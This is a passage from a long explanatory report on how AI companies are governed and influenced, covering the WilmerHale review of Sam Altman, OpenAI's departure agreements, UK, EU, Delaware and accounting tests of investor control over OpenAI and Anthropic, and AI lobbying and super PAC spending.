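Altman agreed to an investigation as part of his return. During the negotiations, he sent Microsoft a plan in which Bret Taylor, one of the proposed new directors, would handle it. Taylor and Larry Summers interviewed several law firms before choosing WilmerHale, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probe Is WilmerHale Test After College President Debacle*. Altman therefore had a say in who would oversee the investigation into him, though Sutskever testified that he had no reason to doubt Taylor's or Summers's independence.

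WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents and interviewed dozens of people. In March 2024 OpenAI published a short summary of the findings and announced that Altman would rejoin the board. WilmerHale found that the previous directors had acted within their broad discretion, but had moved quickly, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond to their concerns. It attributed Altman's dismissal to a breakdown of trust and concluded that his conduct "did not mandate removal".

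That last finding sets a low bar, because a board may have good reason to replace a chief executive even when nothing obliges it to. WilmerHale also concluded that the old board's public statement, which had accused Altman of a lack of candour, "accurately recounted the prior Board's decision and rationales". This could mean that the accusation was true, or only that it was the directors' real reason.

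The summary also rules out concerns about product safety as the cause. Toner has said that Altman several times gave the board inaccurate information about OpenAI's formal safety processes. Both statements can be true if the directors weren't alarmed by any particular product but doubted they would find out if one was dangerous.

OpenAI did not publish the full findings, the interviews or any example of what Altman had or hadn't told the board. As Fortune (2024) noted, the summary did not explain what caused the loss of trust. Outsiders therefore can't check the new board's verdict on Altman. Musk's lawyers complained that OpenAI was disclosing privileged material selectively. In March 2026 the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Pretrial Order No. 2* (2026) barred OpenAI's witnesses from telling the jury that a prominent law firm had conducted an independent investigation,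 and allowed them to say only that the company had consulted lawyers. The judge imposed this limit to avoid a separate trial about the review's quality, without ruling that the review was unsound.

Along with the summary, OpenAI announced a stronger conflict-of-interest policy, more board committees and an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors. A hotline can give directors information that the chief executive hasn't approved. But executives still decide which teams exist to look for problems. Rosie Campbell, who worked on a team preparing for the risks of highly capable AI, testified that she learned in late 2024 that OpenAI was dissolving the team. In September 2026 the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) saw early signs that OpenAI's nonprofit was overseeing the business less closely than intended under its agreements with the state attorneys general, and thought the nonprofit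 might lack the staff and access for that level of oversight. The group acknowledged that much of the relevant information isn't public.

### Departure agreements

People who have left a company can usually speak more freely than those who still work there. But for years, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign an agreement that barred them from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, and from disclosing that they had signed it. Kelsey Piper, a journalist at Vox, revealed the practice in May 2024.

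The pressure to sign came from their equity. Much of the staff's pay came as stakes in OpenAI's profits that vested over time, and employees would expect to keep whatever had vested when they left. According to documents that Piper published, OpenAI could cancel even vested equity if a former employee didn't sign a release within 60 days. It could also bar former employees from the sales where they could exchange their equity for cash.

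Suppose a researcher who is worried about how her company tests its models leaves with $2 million of vested equity. If she refuses to sign an agreement not to criticize the company, she may lose the equity, while any benefit from her warning goes mostly to other people. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on AI governance at OpenAI, refused to sign such an agreement even though he expected to lose equity that he put at about 85% of his family's net worth.

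Altman responded that OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity. But the threat may still have kept people quiet, since OpenAI had no need to carry it out if everyone complied. He also said he hadn't known about the provision and was embarrassed by it. Piper then reported that his signature was on corporate documents that contained it. He had the opportunity to read the provision, but chief executives sign many papers they haven't read closely, so the signature doesn't prove he knew about it.

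Within days, OpenAI promised not to cancel vested equity and removed the terms from its standard departure papers. It also released former employees from the ban on criticism, except where the company had promised not to criticize them in return. The Tech Oversight Project (2025), a campaign group, later included the threats to equity in an investigation that drew on more than 200 sources, including dozens of former employees.

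The agreements became public two months after OpenAI announced its hotline. The announcement described the hotline as a resource for employees and contractors and didn't mention people who had left. It is unclear whether the directors knew by then that the company could punish former staff for speaking.

### Meta, SpaceX, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

Most of the evidence about OpenAI exists because its directors fell out with its chief executive and a rich co-founder sued. No lawsuit has revealed as much about how the boards of other leading AI companies handle AI safety. The lack of similar evidence does not show that their directors are well informed, because it could also result from loyal staff, strict contracts or the absence of a determined opponent in court.

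**Meta.** Authors who sued Meta for training its models on their books obtained an internal memo about LibGen, an online library of pirated books. According to the memo, the AI team was approved to use LibGen after an escalation to "MZ", evidently Mark Zuckerberg. The memo is good evidence that a legally risky decision reached the founder, but it doesn't show whether Meta's directors heard about it. Zuckerberg holds a majority of shareholder votes, so the directors could not have resisted him for long.

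**SpaceX.** The best sworn evidence on Elon Musk's relations with a board comes from Tesla. In 2024 a Delaware judge cancelled his pay package after finding that he had controlled the board's negotiations over it, although he held only about 22% of the votes. The state's supreme court restored the package in December 2025 because it considered cancellation the wrong remedy. Musk has far more formal power at SpaceX, but that alone is not evidence of what its directors know about xAI's models.

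Google DeepMind's founders spent years seeking a more independent legal structure inside Google, but Google ended the talks in 2021, according to the Wall Street Journal. In 2025, 60 British members of parliament accused Google DeepMind of breaking a public safety commitment by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before publishing details of the safety tests. Google said it was honouring its commitments. The dispute was about what the public knew, and the directors of Google's parent company, Alphabet, may have known more.

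Anthropic's safety policy sets out the conditions under which it will develop more capable models. Under the 2024 version, the chief executive and another executive, the Responsible Scaling Officer, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. In February 2026 the company dropped its promise not to train more capable models unless it already had adequate safeguards. It argued that stopping while less careful rivals carried on could leave the world less safe. Anthropic published the new policy, so anyone can compare it with the old one, but outsiders can't see the papers that went to the directors or tell whether management offered them any alternative to the version they approved.

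### The case for strong executives

A chief executive's influence over who joins the board may matter as much as his influence over the documents it receives. In *Co-opted Boards* (2014), the economists Jeffrey Coles, Naveen Daniel and Lalitha Naveen measured the share of directors at large American companies who had joined after the chief executive took office. Where that share was higher, boards were less likely to replace the chief executive after poor results, and they paid him more. These findings are correlations, since directors were not randomly assigned to companies.

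Only one of the five other directors on OpenAI's board in November 2023 had joined after Altman became chief executive in 2019, compared with five of the other six in March 2024. But the one in 2023, Toner, voted to dismiss him, so the date a director joined is a rough guide to that director's loyalty.

There is also a reasonable argument for leaving executives alone. AI companies may have to decide within days how to respond to a rival's model or a newly discovered fault, and part-time directors can't learn enough in that time to improve on the executives' decision. *A Theory of Friendly Boards* (2007), by the economists Renée Adams and Daniel Ferreira, also shows with a mathematical model that a chief executive who expects the board to use information against him will share less of it. A board that supervises less strictly may therefore learn more and give better advice.

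The need for speed is a good reason to let executives decide on releases without a board vote, but not to leave the board uninformed, since an email before the launch of ChatGPT would have taken a few minutes. The argument for friendlier boards also depends on the executive wanting the directors' advice. An executive who mainly wants directors out of the way has little reason to tell even friendly ones much.

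In *Powerful CEOs and Their Impact on Corporate Performance* (2005), Adams, Ferreira and Heitor Almeida also studied large American companies in the 1990s. They counted a chief executive as more powerful if, for example, he had founded the company or was the only executive on its board. Companies with powerful chief executives had more variable share returns, with both better and worse results than other companies. An investor who owns shares in a hundred companies can accept that variation, because gains at some offset losses at others. But good decisions at one AI company don't compensate people harmed by another company's dangerous model.

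## When regulators and courts treat influence as control

The jurors in Musk's lawsuit never reached the questions about Microsoft. Britain's merger regulator, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), had already spent 15 months on a closely related question: whether Microsoft had come to control OpenAI without owning it. If merger law covered only purchases of a majority of shares, a company could avoid review by gaining control through contracts instead.

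Judges and accountants ask similar questions for other purposes. A judge may need to know whether a shareholder is powerful enough to owe duties to the other shareholders, and an accountant may need to know whether an investor should report part of a company's losses as its own. Their definitions of influence differ, so the same investor can count as influential under one rule and as an ordinary shareholder under another.

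### Three levels of control in UK merger law

The CMA's *Mergers* (2025), its current guidance on which deals it can review, distinguishes three levels of control. An investor has material influence if it can affect a company's policy but not determine it. It has de facto control if it can determine policy without a majority of the votes, and a controlling interest if it has a majority. "Policy" means commercial behaviour, including strategy, budgets, major investments and the choice of senior managers. A decision to release a model early would presumably count as commercial, although the list doesn't mention safety.

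The CMA doesn't have to show that an investor has ever used its influence, or tried to, because being able to use it is enough.

The power a shareholding gives depends partly on how many other shareholders vote. In a British company, many major decisions require a special resolution, which needs 75% of the votes cast, so anyone with more than 25% can block one. If holders of only 60% of the votes take part, an investor with 16% can also block one, because it casts 26.7% of the votes (16 ÷ 60). At the same turnout, an investor with 31% casts a majority, and would probably have de facto control if it could rely on that majority at every meeting.

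A right to appoint a director counts even if the investor has never used it. But the CMA considers a single director or observer unlikely to be enough without a large shareholding or some form of dependence.

An investor or supplier can also gain material influence through a contract, without owning any shares, according to *UK CMA Provides First Insights into the Application of UK Merger Control*, a commentary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. One example in the guidance is a supplier that could threaten to withdraw an important input, which the company can't readily buy elsewhere, unless the company follows a particular policy. The example comes close to Pfeffer and Salancik's three conditions for power over an organisation. Dependence counts as material influence only if it lets the supplier influence strategic decisions.

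The CMA may also take into account that a company no longer wants to pursue a strategy because it expects conflict with the investor, even if the investor has not asked it to change course.

### What the CMA found about Microsoft

The CMA opened its investigation on December 8, 2023, because it thought Microsoft might have played an important part in Altman's return. It questioned both companies and read their internal documents about the crisis, the negotiations before their 2023 agreements, and how the partnership worked afterwards. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) is the published version of its decision of March 5, 2025, with many passages blacked out.

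Microsoft acknowledged in May 2024 that it had been able to materially influence OpenAI's policy since 2019. The admission probably helped Microsoft, because the CMA normally has only four months after a deal to refer it for an in-depth investigation. That period had long passed for influence gained in 2019, but it might not have for influence first gained during the crisis of November 2023. The admission is still believable, because the CMA had reached the same view on its own.

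OpenAI's account changed more. OpenAI initially told the CMA that Microsoft had neither material influence nor de facto control. It stressed that it alone decided which models to develop and how to divide its resources between research, safety work and commercial products. In September 2024 it described Microsoft's position over five critical inputs, which are redacted, and gave examples of how Microsoft had used these potential levers.

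By then OpenAI was preparing to restructure and needed Microsoft's consent, so it had a reason to emphasise Microsoft's power to a regulator that might curb that power. In October 2024 OpenAI also told the CMA that Microsoft had an incentive to use one of its rights over the restructuring to gain more influence. The right's name is redacted, but the CMA classed it as a protection for financial investors, which fits the approval right in OpenAI's 2019 memo. The CMA thought the way Microsoft "may have used this right" was consistent with a high degree of influence. This is the most direct evidence so far that Microsoft used its veto as leverage, though it comes from OpenAI, which was negotiating against Microsoft.

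The CMA examined governance, compute and intellectual property as possible sources of control. On governance, it regarded most of Microsoft's vetoes as typical investor protections. Microsoft's 2019 and 2021 agreements had also let it appoint a director to the nonprofit's board, but it never did. Microsoft dealt regularly with OpenAI's senior managers, and the CMA saw instances where Microsoft had used its position as the largest funder to exert considerable influence over OpenAI's commercial policy. One redacted example dates from before the January 2023 agreements and may concern the revenue target that Altman described to his staff.

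Microsoft's influence as a funder also had limits. OpenAI's nonprofit board had grown from four members to ten by January 2025, and OpenAI had raised money from many other investors and obtained a $4.4 billion credit line from banks.

The evidence on compute was stronger. The CMA found that being OpenAI's exclusive supplier gave Microsoft a way to put significant pressure on it. A redacted action by Microsoft had affected OpenAI's ability to sell its models and to work with companies that used other clouds, though this evidence did not concern safety. In January 2025 the companies replaced Microsoft's exclusivity over most new capacity with a right of first refusal. Microsoft remained the exclusive supplier of compute for OpenAI's API, the service through which other companies build its models into their software.

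Microsoft held an exclusive licence to most of the intellectual property OpenAI developed, and some provisions required Microsoft's consent. Early in 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with one of Microsoft's products. The collaboration didn't go ahead, but the published text doesn't show that Microsoft stopped it. Microsoft seems to have been content for OpenAI to make a deal with Apple. It also told the CMA that OpenAI had launched a business version of ChatGPT aimed directly at Microsoft's own customers.

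The CMA considered Microsoft an "influential actor, rather than a driver" in the events of November 2023. Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but OpenAI's staff and executives had also pressed the board. Microsoft's part in choosing the new directors was "not decisive". The CMA had documents from both companies, so its view deserves more weight than an impression from the text messages that Musk's side released, but the passage that follows this finding is blacked out.

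The CMA concluded that Microsoft had "a high level of material influence" over OpenAI's commercial policy and used it to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own objectives. But OpenAI had found new investors, arranged to get compute elsewhere and pursued deals that didn't suit Microsoft, so Microsoft couldn't determine the policy. Microsoft's influence had not increased to de facto control, so the CMA had no merger to review.

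### Too early in 2019 and too late in 2023

The CMA had two earlier chances to investigate. In 2019 it saw no reason to, because the AI industry was at a much earlier stage and OpenAI sold nothing in the UK. On February 1, 2023, Microsoft sent the CMA a briefing note about the new agreements. OpenAI was famous by then, but the CMA decided that Microsoft had probably had material influence since 2019 and that the new agreements hadn't changed that influence.

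An investment in any young company could escape review in the same way. The CMA can generally review a deal only if the target has enough UK sales, or if the two businesses together supply a large enough share of some product or service in the UK. A start-up without a product usually meets neither test. By the time it has grown enough to meet one, the four months have run out. The investor can then go from slight to extensive material influence without giving the CMA new grounds for review.

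The partnership also changed while the CMA was studying it. Microsoft gave up its board observer seat in July 2024 and much of its exclusivity six weeks before the decision. The CMA judged the partnership "in its current form" and gave particular weight to OpenAI's reduced reliance on Microsoft for compute. It did not decide whether Microsoft had held de facto control earlier, for example in spring 2024, when it had both an observer and exclusivity.

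*Open and shut?*, an analysis by another law firm, Macfarlanes, raises the possibility that the companies changed some terms in response to the investigation. If so, the CMA reduced OpenAI's dependence without making a ruling. But OpenAI also needed far more compute than before, which explains the new terms at least as well. Macfarlanes also notes that the formal merger inquiry lasted one day, from March 4 to March 5, after 15 months of preliminary work.

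### Criticism from both directions

The campaign group Foxglove said the decision showed that the CMA had been "defanged", according to Law Society Gazette's *Britain ends probe into Microsoft’s AI deal* (2025). Foxglove pointed to the government's call for regulators to help the economy grow. Ministers had also appointed a former Amazon executive as the CMA's interim chair six weeks before the decision.

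That pressure can't explain the time limit, since the CMA had already concluded in February 2023 that Microsoft's influence dated from 2019. Political pressure could have had more effect on the CMA's judgement of whether Microsoft had since gained de facto control, but nobody has published evidence that it did. Macfarlanes thinks the facts supported the outcome, and that the CMA may have been relieved to avoid a contentious full review.

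The CMA did not assess whether the partnership harmed competition, and it stated that its decision "does not constitute a finding that no competition concerns arise".

Business lawyers have the opposite complaint, that the CMA can review too many deals. In its response to a government consultation, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb argued that the broad threshold for material influence creates significant uncertainty about which deals qualify. According to Linklaters, the government proposed in January 2026 to replace the CMA's open-ended list of factors for judging material influence with an exhaustive one. Davis Polk points out that the factors would stay the same and leave the CMA wide discretion. Microsoft's influence over OpenAI came from funding, supply contracts and licences, so an exhaustive list that kept financial and commercial agreements would probably still cover it. The government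 announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026 but had not yet published its formal response to the consultation, according to Norton Rose Fulbright.

### Anthropic, Mistral and the European Commission

The FTC's staff redacted the names of the cloud companies that had the right to consult with their AI partners. The CMA's decisions on Anthropic partly fill this gap by showing that both Amazon and Google could consult with and advise Anthropic's management on significant business issues.

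In *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), the CMA left open whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. It couldn't review the deal either way, because Anthropic's UK sales were below the £70 million threshold that then applied, and the CMA found no product or service of which the two companies together supplied 25%.

Two months later, the CMA decided in *Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that Google did not have material influence over Anthropic. Google held non-voting shares and had no right to a board seat. Other investors had the same or similar consultation rights, and their interests might conflict with Google's. Anthropic bought compute from both Amazon and Google, and nothing in its agreements with Google on compute, distribution or funding gave Google a material say in its commercial policy. The CMA found no evidence in internal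 documents that Anthropic deferred to Google's interests, and most contact between the companies was technical. This is good evidence that having several suppliers protected Anthropic in 2024, when its commitments to them were much smaller.

Google's consultation rights were in a side letter from October 2022, but the CMA learned of them only in April 2024, while it was looking into Amazon. The law makes some allowance for this, since the four months start only when a deal becomes public or the CMA hears of it.

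Amazon agreed in April 2026 to invest another $5 billion in Anthropic, and perhaps $20 billion more over time, according to Bloomberg's *Amazon to Invest an Additional $5 Billion in Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's sales are now so large that having less than 1% of them in the UK would be enough to meet the current £100 million test. The CMA never decided whether Amazon already had material influence over Anthropic, so it might be able to treat a later deal as the one that created that influence.

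Microsoft's partnership with Mistral, a French AI developer, combined compute, distribution and a convertible loan. In May 2024, the CMA found that the partnership did not let Microsoft materially influence Mistral's commercial policy (Gemmell, 2024, *Microsoft partnership with France’s Mistral AI won’t face British antitrust probe*). MLex's *UK decision not to probe Microsoft-Mistral leaves more questions than answers* warned that the CMA's approach could catch only a few of the cases where one company comes to depend on another, and so treat similar companies unequally.

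The free-expression group Article 19 (2024) argued that large technology companies had structured such partnerships to avoid scrutiny. Non-voting shares and consultation rights are harder to review than a takeover. But Anthropic itself wanted to sell shares without votes, to keep outside investors from choosing its board, so the structure of the deals alone can't show that it was meant to avoid scrutiny.

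EU merger law requires the European Commission to establish "decisive influence", which is harder than establishing the "material influence" the CMA needs, as The Global Legal Post explains. The Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI did not need a formal investigation. Margrethe Vestager, then the EU's competition commissioner, explained in a speech that June that Microsoft had not acquired control of OpenAI on a lasting basis. She added that her staff would ask further questions about the exclusivity terms.

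### Delaware and Musk's pay at Tesla

In Delaware, a shareholder who controls a company owes duties to the others. If the controller makes a deal with the company, the defendants may have to prove in court that it was entirely fair, unless independent directors or the other shareholders properly approved it.

Kathaleen McCormick, the judge who cancelled Elon Musk's Tesla pay, found that he had controlled the negotiations over it. She relied on his dominance as chief executive and his close ties to the people who were supposed to bargain with him, as well as his 21.9% of the votes. Tesla's top lawyer, who worked on the package, had been Musk's divorce lawyer. Delaware's supreme court later restored the pay without deciding whether she was right about control.

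By then the state legislature had narrowed the test. Since March 2025, a shareholder has counted as controlling in only three situations:

- It holds a majority of the votes for directors.
- It has the right to choose a majority of the board.
- It holds at least a third of the votes and also has managerial authority, which together give it power equivalent to a majority holder's.

Under these rules, Musk's 21.9% stake would have been too small to make him a controller, even if every director had deferred to him. Shareholders can still challenge a deal on the grounds that the directors who approved it weren't independent. Companies can now predict much better whether they have a controlling shareholder, but a judge can no longer use the kind of evidence McCormick relied on to treat someone with a small stake as a controller.

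OpenAI's business became a Delaware corporation in a restructuring in October 2025. Microsoft held about 27% of it afterward. Because that is less than a third and Microsoft appoints no directors, it isn't a controlling stockholder. The OpenAI Foundation held about 26%, but it is very likely a controlling stockholder because it appoints the whole board.

### Microsoft's accounts

Accountants use the term "significant influence" for an investor's ability to affect a company's operating and financial policies. Under American rules, they presume that an investor with at least 20% of the voting shares has significant influence, and that an investor with less does not. Evidence can overturn either presumption. Accountants look for board seats, a role in making policy, large transactions between the two companies, exchanges of managers and the company's dependence on the investor's technology.

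An investor with significant influence over a company generally uses the equity method, recording its share of the company's profits and losses in its own accounts. If it owns 30% of a company that loses $10 billion, its own profit falls by $3 billion, even though it pays out no cash. An investor with control instead adds all of the company's revenue, costs and debts to its own.

Microsoft's annual report for the year to June 2024 states that the company used the equity method to account for its investment in OpenAI. Its accountants therefore placed Microsoft between a passive investor and a controlling one, much as the CMA did. In the quarter to September 2025 alone, the investment reduced Microsoft's net income by $3.1 billion.

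But the accounting is weaker evidence of influence than it looks. Until the restructuring, Microsoft's stake was in a limited liability company. American companies generally apply the equity method to stakes of more than 3% to 5% in partnerships and in limited liability companies that keep a separate account for each owner. An investor can pass that threshold with very little say in how the business is run.

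### One investor under five tests

Suppose Larkfield AI, the fictional company that shortened its safety tests, is a Delaware corporation with £150 million of sales in Britain. Last month a cloud company called Tern bought shares with 24% of Larkfield's votes and took a board observer's seat. Tern also became Larkfield's exclusive supplier of compute for five years and gained a veto over sales of Larkfield's models through other clouds. Larkfield still chooses its own chief executive and has just raised money from one of Tern's rivals.

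| Test | Does Tern meet it? | Main reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK: material influence | Very likely | Larkfield depends on Tern for compute and needs its consent to sell elsewhere |
| UK: de facto control | Probably not | Larkfield can still act against Tern's interests |
| EU: decisive influence | Probably not | Tern has no veto over the budget, business plan or senior managers |
| Delaware: controlling stockholder | No | Tern has less than a third of the votes and can't choose the board |
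| US accounting: significant influence | Presumably | Tern has more than 20% of the votes |

If Tern exchanged its shares for non-voting ones, the CMA would probably still find material influence, as it did for Microsoft, because the supply contract would be the same. But the accountants would lose their presumption and have to rely on the other evidence.

If Tern kept its votes but the supply contract and the veto ended, the accountants would still start by presuming that it had influence. But the CMA would have little left to rely on, because a Delaware company can make most major decisions by a simple majority, and a shareholder with 24% of the votes usually can't block them.

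If Tern raised its stake to 34%, a Delaware judge would have to consider whether it also had managerial authority, and an exclusive supply contract might not be enough to show that. If Tern had signed the same agreements publicly five years ago, when Larkfield was a start-up with no customers, it would have just as much influence today, but the CMA couldn't review the deal.

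## Lobbying and election spending on AI law

Delaware's legislature narrowed the state's definition of a controlling shareholder about 14 months after a Delaware judge cancelled Elon Musk's pay at Tesla. In the meantime, Musk had moved Tesla's legal home to Texas and urged other companies to leave Delaware. The press reported that Meta was considering it. Delaware gets a large part of its revenue from the companies registered there, so its legislators had good reason to please companies that might leave, whether or not those companies had asked for anything.

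Legislators who write laws on AI itself face the same kind of pressure. Companies and investors threaten to leave a state or market, hire lobbyists, fund trade associations, supply draft bills and finance election campaigns. Most of this is legal and routine, and it is hard to tell whether it changed a law. But successive versions of a bill are usually public, so it is possible to compare what a company asked for with what legislators changed.

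### Lobbyists, trade groups and draft bills

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every three months what they spent and which subjects they raised. Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other big technology company, according to *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026). POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million in the same quarter, 61% more than a year earlier. Quartz (2026) gives separate figures for Anthropic and OpenAI in the previous quarter. The table's other figures come from two Axios reports on the filings, *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026) and *Meta tops spending again as AI lobbying heats up* (2025).

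| Company | US federal lobbying in one quarter | Quarter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Meta | $5.9 million | July–September 2026 |
| Amazon | $4.4 million | January–March 2026 |
| Google | $2.9 million | January–March 2026 |
| Apple | $2.5 million | July–September 2025 |
| Microsoft | $2.0 million | July–September 2025 |
| Anthropic | $1.97 million | April–June 2026 |
| Nvidia | $1.9 million | July–September 2025 |
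| OpenAI | $1.2 million | April–June 2026 |

A company reports one total for all its lobbying, so Meta's figure also covers privacy, trade and online safety. Bloomberg Government's *AI Companies Spend Record Amount on Lobbying* (2026) gives a figure closer to AI lobbying alone. It found that clients of every kind paid Washington lobbyists almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025.

These sums are small for the companies, but they pay for many lobbyists. Anthropic's lobbying in the second quarter cost about 0.02% of what it spent on compute and infrastructure in the third. Issue One, a campaign group, counted 324 lobbyists working for Alphabet, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, or about three for every five members of Congress.

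In the EU, companies estimate their own yearly lobbying spending for a public register. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two groups that campaign against corporate lobbying, added up the entries in 2025 and found that the digital industry was spending €151 million a year. Meta spent the most, at €10 million, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon spent about €7 million each.

A trade association lobbies for many companies at once. This spreads the cost and lets a company stay on good terms with a legislator while an association it funds opposes her bill. Lobbying filings show what the association spent but not which members wanted the bill stopped.

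Companies also give legislators draft legislation. A legislator may have only a few staff to cover dozens of subjects, so a usable draft can save them weeks. In *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (2006), the political scientist Richard Hall and the economist Alan Deardorff argued that most lobbying works this way. In their account, lobbyists mainly help legislators who already agree with them get more done, and rarely convert opponents.

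On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. Anthropic had campaigned for stronger federal safeguards, but safety advocates called its draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). Under the draft, the evaluators who test models would need no licence, and the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic called this wording "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it.

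A company can sincerely want regulation and still prefer a version that restricts it less. Anthropic may also have judged that a stricter bill would never pass. The members of Congress who received the draft presumably knew who had written it, but the public did not. If one of them had introduced it as their own, voters would have had no easy way to learn that a company regulated by the bill had written the bill's limits on the government's power. The leak exposed an attempt to influence the law, but the only documented effect so far is a change to Anthropic's own draft after critics read it.

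### Three laws before and after pressure

Two American bills and one European law changed substantially while companies were lobbying on them.

| Provision | Earlier text | Later text |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 1047: supervision | A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division | No such agency |
| SB 1047: fines | Possible before any harm had happened | Possible only after harm or when public safety is under imminent threat |
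| New York's RAISE Act: maximum fines | $10 million, then $30 million for repeat violations | $1 million, then $3 million |
| RAISE Act: dangerous models | A ban on releasing a model that creates an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No such ban |
| EU AI Act: duty to assess and reduce risks | All "foundation models" (general-purpose models such as GPT-4) | Only the most powerful ones, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations |

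SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener, would have required any developer that spent more than $100 million training a model to write a safety plan and take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes. In July 2024 Anthropic wrote that it would support the bill if the legislature amended it to drop the new agency, the references to perjury and most enforcement before harm occurred. The company argued that the science of AI safety was too young for officials to prescribe methods, and that companies would take more care if they were liable for the results.

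The amendments of August 2024 made many of the changes Anthropic had requested. Wiener, who wrote the bill, said that he had accepted "very reasonable amendments" and believed he had addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and others in the industry. This is about as good as public evidence of influence gets, because the request came first, the text changed to match it, and Wiener cited the request as a reason. The bill still required cloud companies to identify customers buying very large amounts of compute, although Anthropic had asked to remove that requirement. Other companies had made similar complaints, so the changes can't be attributed to Anthropic alone.

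Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then told California's governor, Gavin Newsom, that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he wasn't certain. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and the start-up investor Y Combinator campaigned against the bill, arguing that it would hurt start-ups and openly available models. Wiener accused both of making inaccurate claims about it. OpenAI, Google, Meta and several Democratic members of Congress also opposed it. Newsom vetoed it in September.

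It is much harder to say who caused the veto. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes it to concerns that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation, which the investors shared. But in his veto message Newsom also objected that the bill ignored smaller models that could be just as dangerous, and no investor had asked him to regulate those. Because so many opponents wanted the same result, the documents can't show whether any one of them was necessary. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, a lighter law that Anthropic had endorsed. It requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

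Technology companies and investors also lobbied against the original version of New York's RAISE Act, but it became law after legislators agreed to amend it. The legislature passed the bill in June 2025, and Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December. Her office had first proposed replacing most of the text with that of California's SB 53. The final version follows SB 53 closely, though it keeps a shorter deadline for reporting incidents.

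The changes favoured the industry, but they have two good explanations besides lobbying. Companies already had to obey California's law, and Governor Hochul might reasonably have wanted New York's to match it. Also, about eight days before she signed, President Trump had issued an executive order directing his administration to challenge state AI laws, which made an unusual law riskier to defend. A lobbyist's early draft that matched her proposal would be strong evidence that lobbying caused the changes, but no such draft is public.

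The order of events counts against the popular explanation that lobbying by Mistral, a French developer, and Aleph Alpha, a German one, led the EU to place heavier duties only on the most powerful AI models. The European Parliament's text of June 2023 gave every foundation model substantial duties, but in October negotiators broadly agreed on two tiers. In November, after the two companies had lobbied their governments, France, Germany and Italy proposed replacing binding rules for foundation models with codes of conduct, initially without penalties. The final law kept binding duties for all general-purpose models, so the companies and their governments didn't get what they asked for in November, although they may have helped to make some of the duties lighter.

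OpenAI had lobbied earlier, telling EU officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not automatically count as high-risk, TIME reported in 2023. According to TIME, the Parliament's text did not treat them that way. This matches OpenAI's request, but the Parliament also created separate duties for such models.

### Threats to leave

In May 2023 Sam Altman said that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's AI law but would "cease operating" in Europe if it could not. A few days later he said the company had no plans to leave. Such a threat is easy to make, but carrying it out would mean giving up a market of about 450 million people to competitors. A threat to withhold a single product is more believable, because a company can delay that product in Europe while it sells everything else.

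OpenAI used a milder version in California, warning that SB 1047 could drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state. Wiener correctly replied that moving would not exempt a company from the bill, which covered any developer doing business in California. But the state could still lose offices and tax revenue, and a governor may care more about those than about which companies a bill covers. Delaware is in a weaker position than California or the EU because a company can reincorporate elsewhere without losing customers.

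### The rival super PACs

A super PAC is an American political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, usually on advertising for or against candidates, but may not give candidates money. In *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, Stan (2026) puts spending by AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats in the 2026 elections.

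Leading the Future, a super PAC network that began in August 2025, supports light regulation and a single national law that overrides state ones. It has one super PAC for supporting Democrats and another for Republicans. Stan reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among its biggest donors. The Brockmans gave their own money, so their donations are much weaker evidence of OpenAI's policy than of what Greg Brockman wants.

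Leading the Future announced a fundraising total of more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates by April 2026, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That July, a tracker run by the newsletter Citation Needed showed $75.8 million raised in the filings of the network's three super PACs. Part of the gap may be money promised but not yet paid, and part may belong to the network's nonprofit, Build American AI. Such a nonprofit can run advertisements that praise or criticise a candidate's record on AI without naming its donors, as long as it avoids phrases such as "vote for" or "defeat", according to NOTUS.

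Meta set up its own groups and aimed them mainly at state politics. A Meta executive quoted by Quartz blamed a "growing patchwork of inconsistent regulations" for the decision. The company gave $45 million to the American Technology Excellence Project, a super PAC, and $20 million to a California group. The groups returned $25 million of this in July and August 2026, according to New York Times reporting relayed in *Zuckerberg's $65M Political Power Play Takes A Turn* (Anastasakos, 2026). Meta called the refunds "adjustments" and didn't explain them.

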